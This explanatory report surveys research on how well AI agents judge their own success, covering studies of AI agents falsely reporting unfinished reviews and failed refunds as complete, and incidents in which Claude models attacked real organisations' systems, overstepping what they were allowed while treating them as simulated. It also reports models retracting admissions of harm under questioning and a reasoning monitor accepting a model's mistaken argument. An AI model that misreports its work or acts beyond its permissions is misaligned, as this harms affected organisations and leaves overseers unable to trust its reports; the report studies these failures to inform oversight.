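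Estimates made after the work also did poorly at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the agent and draws its attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task, about a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a setting it needed. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

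The difference between the two stages could easily be due to chance. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. After the work, the intervals for GPT and Claude both include 0.5, so these results don't establish that either model did better than guessing at that stage.

Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates of success by 12 to 15 percentage points. In one case, a patch that later failed added a field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave the field out of its output.

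For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered the estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones, which suggests that it helped the agents find real faults, though the difference could also be due to chance. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues show that a simple statistical correction to GPT's original estimates produced better calibration than the prompt did. But because those estimates distinguished so poorly between successful and failed patches, the corrected ones were probably all close to the overall success rate.

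A bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23, and the share of failed patches that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. If a company accepted every patch at or above that 70% level, the stricter review would cost an extra $87 across the 300 attempts and prevent about 58 wrong acceptances, or about $1.50 for each one prevented. For most software, a faulty patch would cost far more than that, though this calculation leaves out the good patches that the stricter review would also reject.

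Asking several models for a verdict did little to prevent mistakes. For 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the chance of success was above 50%, but only 13% of these shared verdicts were right. The models tended to make the same mistake, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

### From confidence in each step to confidence in the whole

Most tasks for AI agents take many steps, and an agent might try to calculate its confidence in the whole task from its confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why this can fail even if the agent's confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed half the time. An agent that gives each step a credence of 0.5 is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the task. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads,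 the task succeeds half the time, and if the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the task always fails.

The courier with 100 parcels faced the same difficulty. Agents can also often fix a failed step by trying again, so multiplying the steps' chances of success may underestimate the chance of completing the task.

An agent can instead estimate its chance of completing the whole task at several points during the work. Lin and colleagues tested this with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence didn't consistently do better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

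They also found that averaging over all these points can hide overconfidence late in a task. Suppose an agent always estimates a 60% chance of success. Of the runs it judges early on, 70% succeed, but of the runs that reach a later point, only 50% do. If it makes equal numbers of early and late estimates, it looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is too confident near the end, when it has to decide whether to stop.

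### Reporting unfinished work as finished

Developers have released more capable models since Kaddour and colleagues ran their tests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on jobs that required reviewing a set of files, such as auditing security or checking mathematical proofs. They kept each set small enough for the model to take in at once. They also used a lenient standard, counting a file as looked at if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

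In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent didn't look at every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. It admitted the gap in only about one in five. Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete runs, while Grok-4.6 did so in only 10% but didn't mention the gap in 66%.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file. Requiring agents to share the work with other agents increased the number of files they covered, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

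An agent could have settled most of this doubt by comparing the list of files with a record of the ones it had opened. Smyth and colleagues measured what agents reported but didn't ask how confident they were. An agent might have wrongly believed its review was complete, or it might have had the information and failed to report it. The results therefore don't show whether newer models are better calibrated than the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested.

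Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service conversations in which system records showed whether the agent had done the job. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund. Agents made false claims like this in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, though telecom was the only such setting and may have differed in other ways.

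A customer needs the reverse of these figures, the probability that an agent has failed if it claims success. Even if agents always reported their real successes, a claim of success on an airline task would be at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as likely after a success as after a failure. About 78% of the airline tasks succeeded, so a claim of success would raise the customer's credence that the task succeeded from 0.78 to about 0.89. The likelihood ratio would be about 30 on telecom tasks, and it was 20 for one pass of the paperclip inspection.

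Advani also analysed coding agents that used older models, such as GPT-4o, to carry out tasks in personal apps. In 75.8% of the failed runs where an agent recorded a verdict, it recorded a success. In another 3,120 runs, the agent stopped partway through without recording a verdict. These figures wouldn't reveal an agent that finished the job and then kept checking it, so they don't measure how common over-verification is.

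Having a second AI model check the agent's work may not solve the problem. Advani asked five models to judge whether the customer-service agents had succeeded, and none achieved an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task. The judges gave much higher scores to conversations containing confident phrases such as "successfully", whether or not the agent had succeeded. A simple program that counted words and phrases reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen before, because it had learned from labelled examples that such phrases often accompany a false claim. Checking the database directly would avoid the problem, because the agent's wording doesn't affect whether a refund is recorded there.

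### Taking the real world for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models took harmful actions against real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

In one incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. At the time, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but it tended to treat signs of the real internet as signs of an unusually elaborate simulation.

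The simulation the models were considering was an ordinary test environment built by a contractor. They could have tested for it, unlike the simulations sceptics discuss, which no observation could expose. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1,000:1 that it is in such a test environment. It then sees five independent signs of the real internet, each ten times as likely if the internet is real. The odds should now be 100:1 that the internet is real. An agent can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the simulation reproduces everything it sees, but a simulation that elaborate was much less probable in the first place.

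An internal research model ran tests and spent a long time examining whether its surroundings were real, but still wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. However, when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the incident, it continued in most cases, so stopping may have been luck.

The stakes should also have made the models more cautious. At one point, Mythos 5 gave a 5% probability that its target was real. By the action-threshold formula, continuing was then the better choice only if harming a real organisation was less than 19 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. When a researcher asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, with no new evidence about the target. When Anthropic asked the model similar questions after other admissions of possible harm, the model withdrew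 the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

Better calibration might not have been enough to make Mythos 5 stop, since an agent's credence can do that only if it affects how the agent acts. In one set of replays, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of the replays with or without the added evidence. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

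The model's statements also may not have reflected its credences. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but it later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what they said. Mythos 5 was more willing to acknowledge possible harm when promised that the operators wouldn't read its answer. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected are also statements by models, though those agents had no obvious reason to understate a risk.

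Two of the other models made a different mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 considered the possibility that its target belonged to an unrelated organisation in only 1% of its recorded reasoning. Better evidence that the machines were real wouldn't have corrected this assumption. The models needed to know what the task permitted, and only the people who set it could have told them.

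Anthropic also tested an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken argument that the environment was simulated, a judgement it was supposed to check.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed the least biased reasoning in Anthropic's tests. In a simulated version of the incident, they took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, and each time only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true in the tests, so the results don't show how often the newer models would make the same judgement on the real internet.
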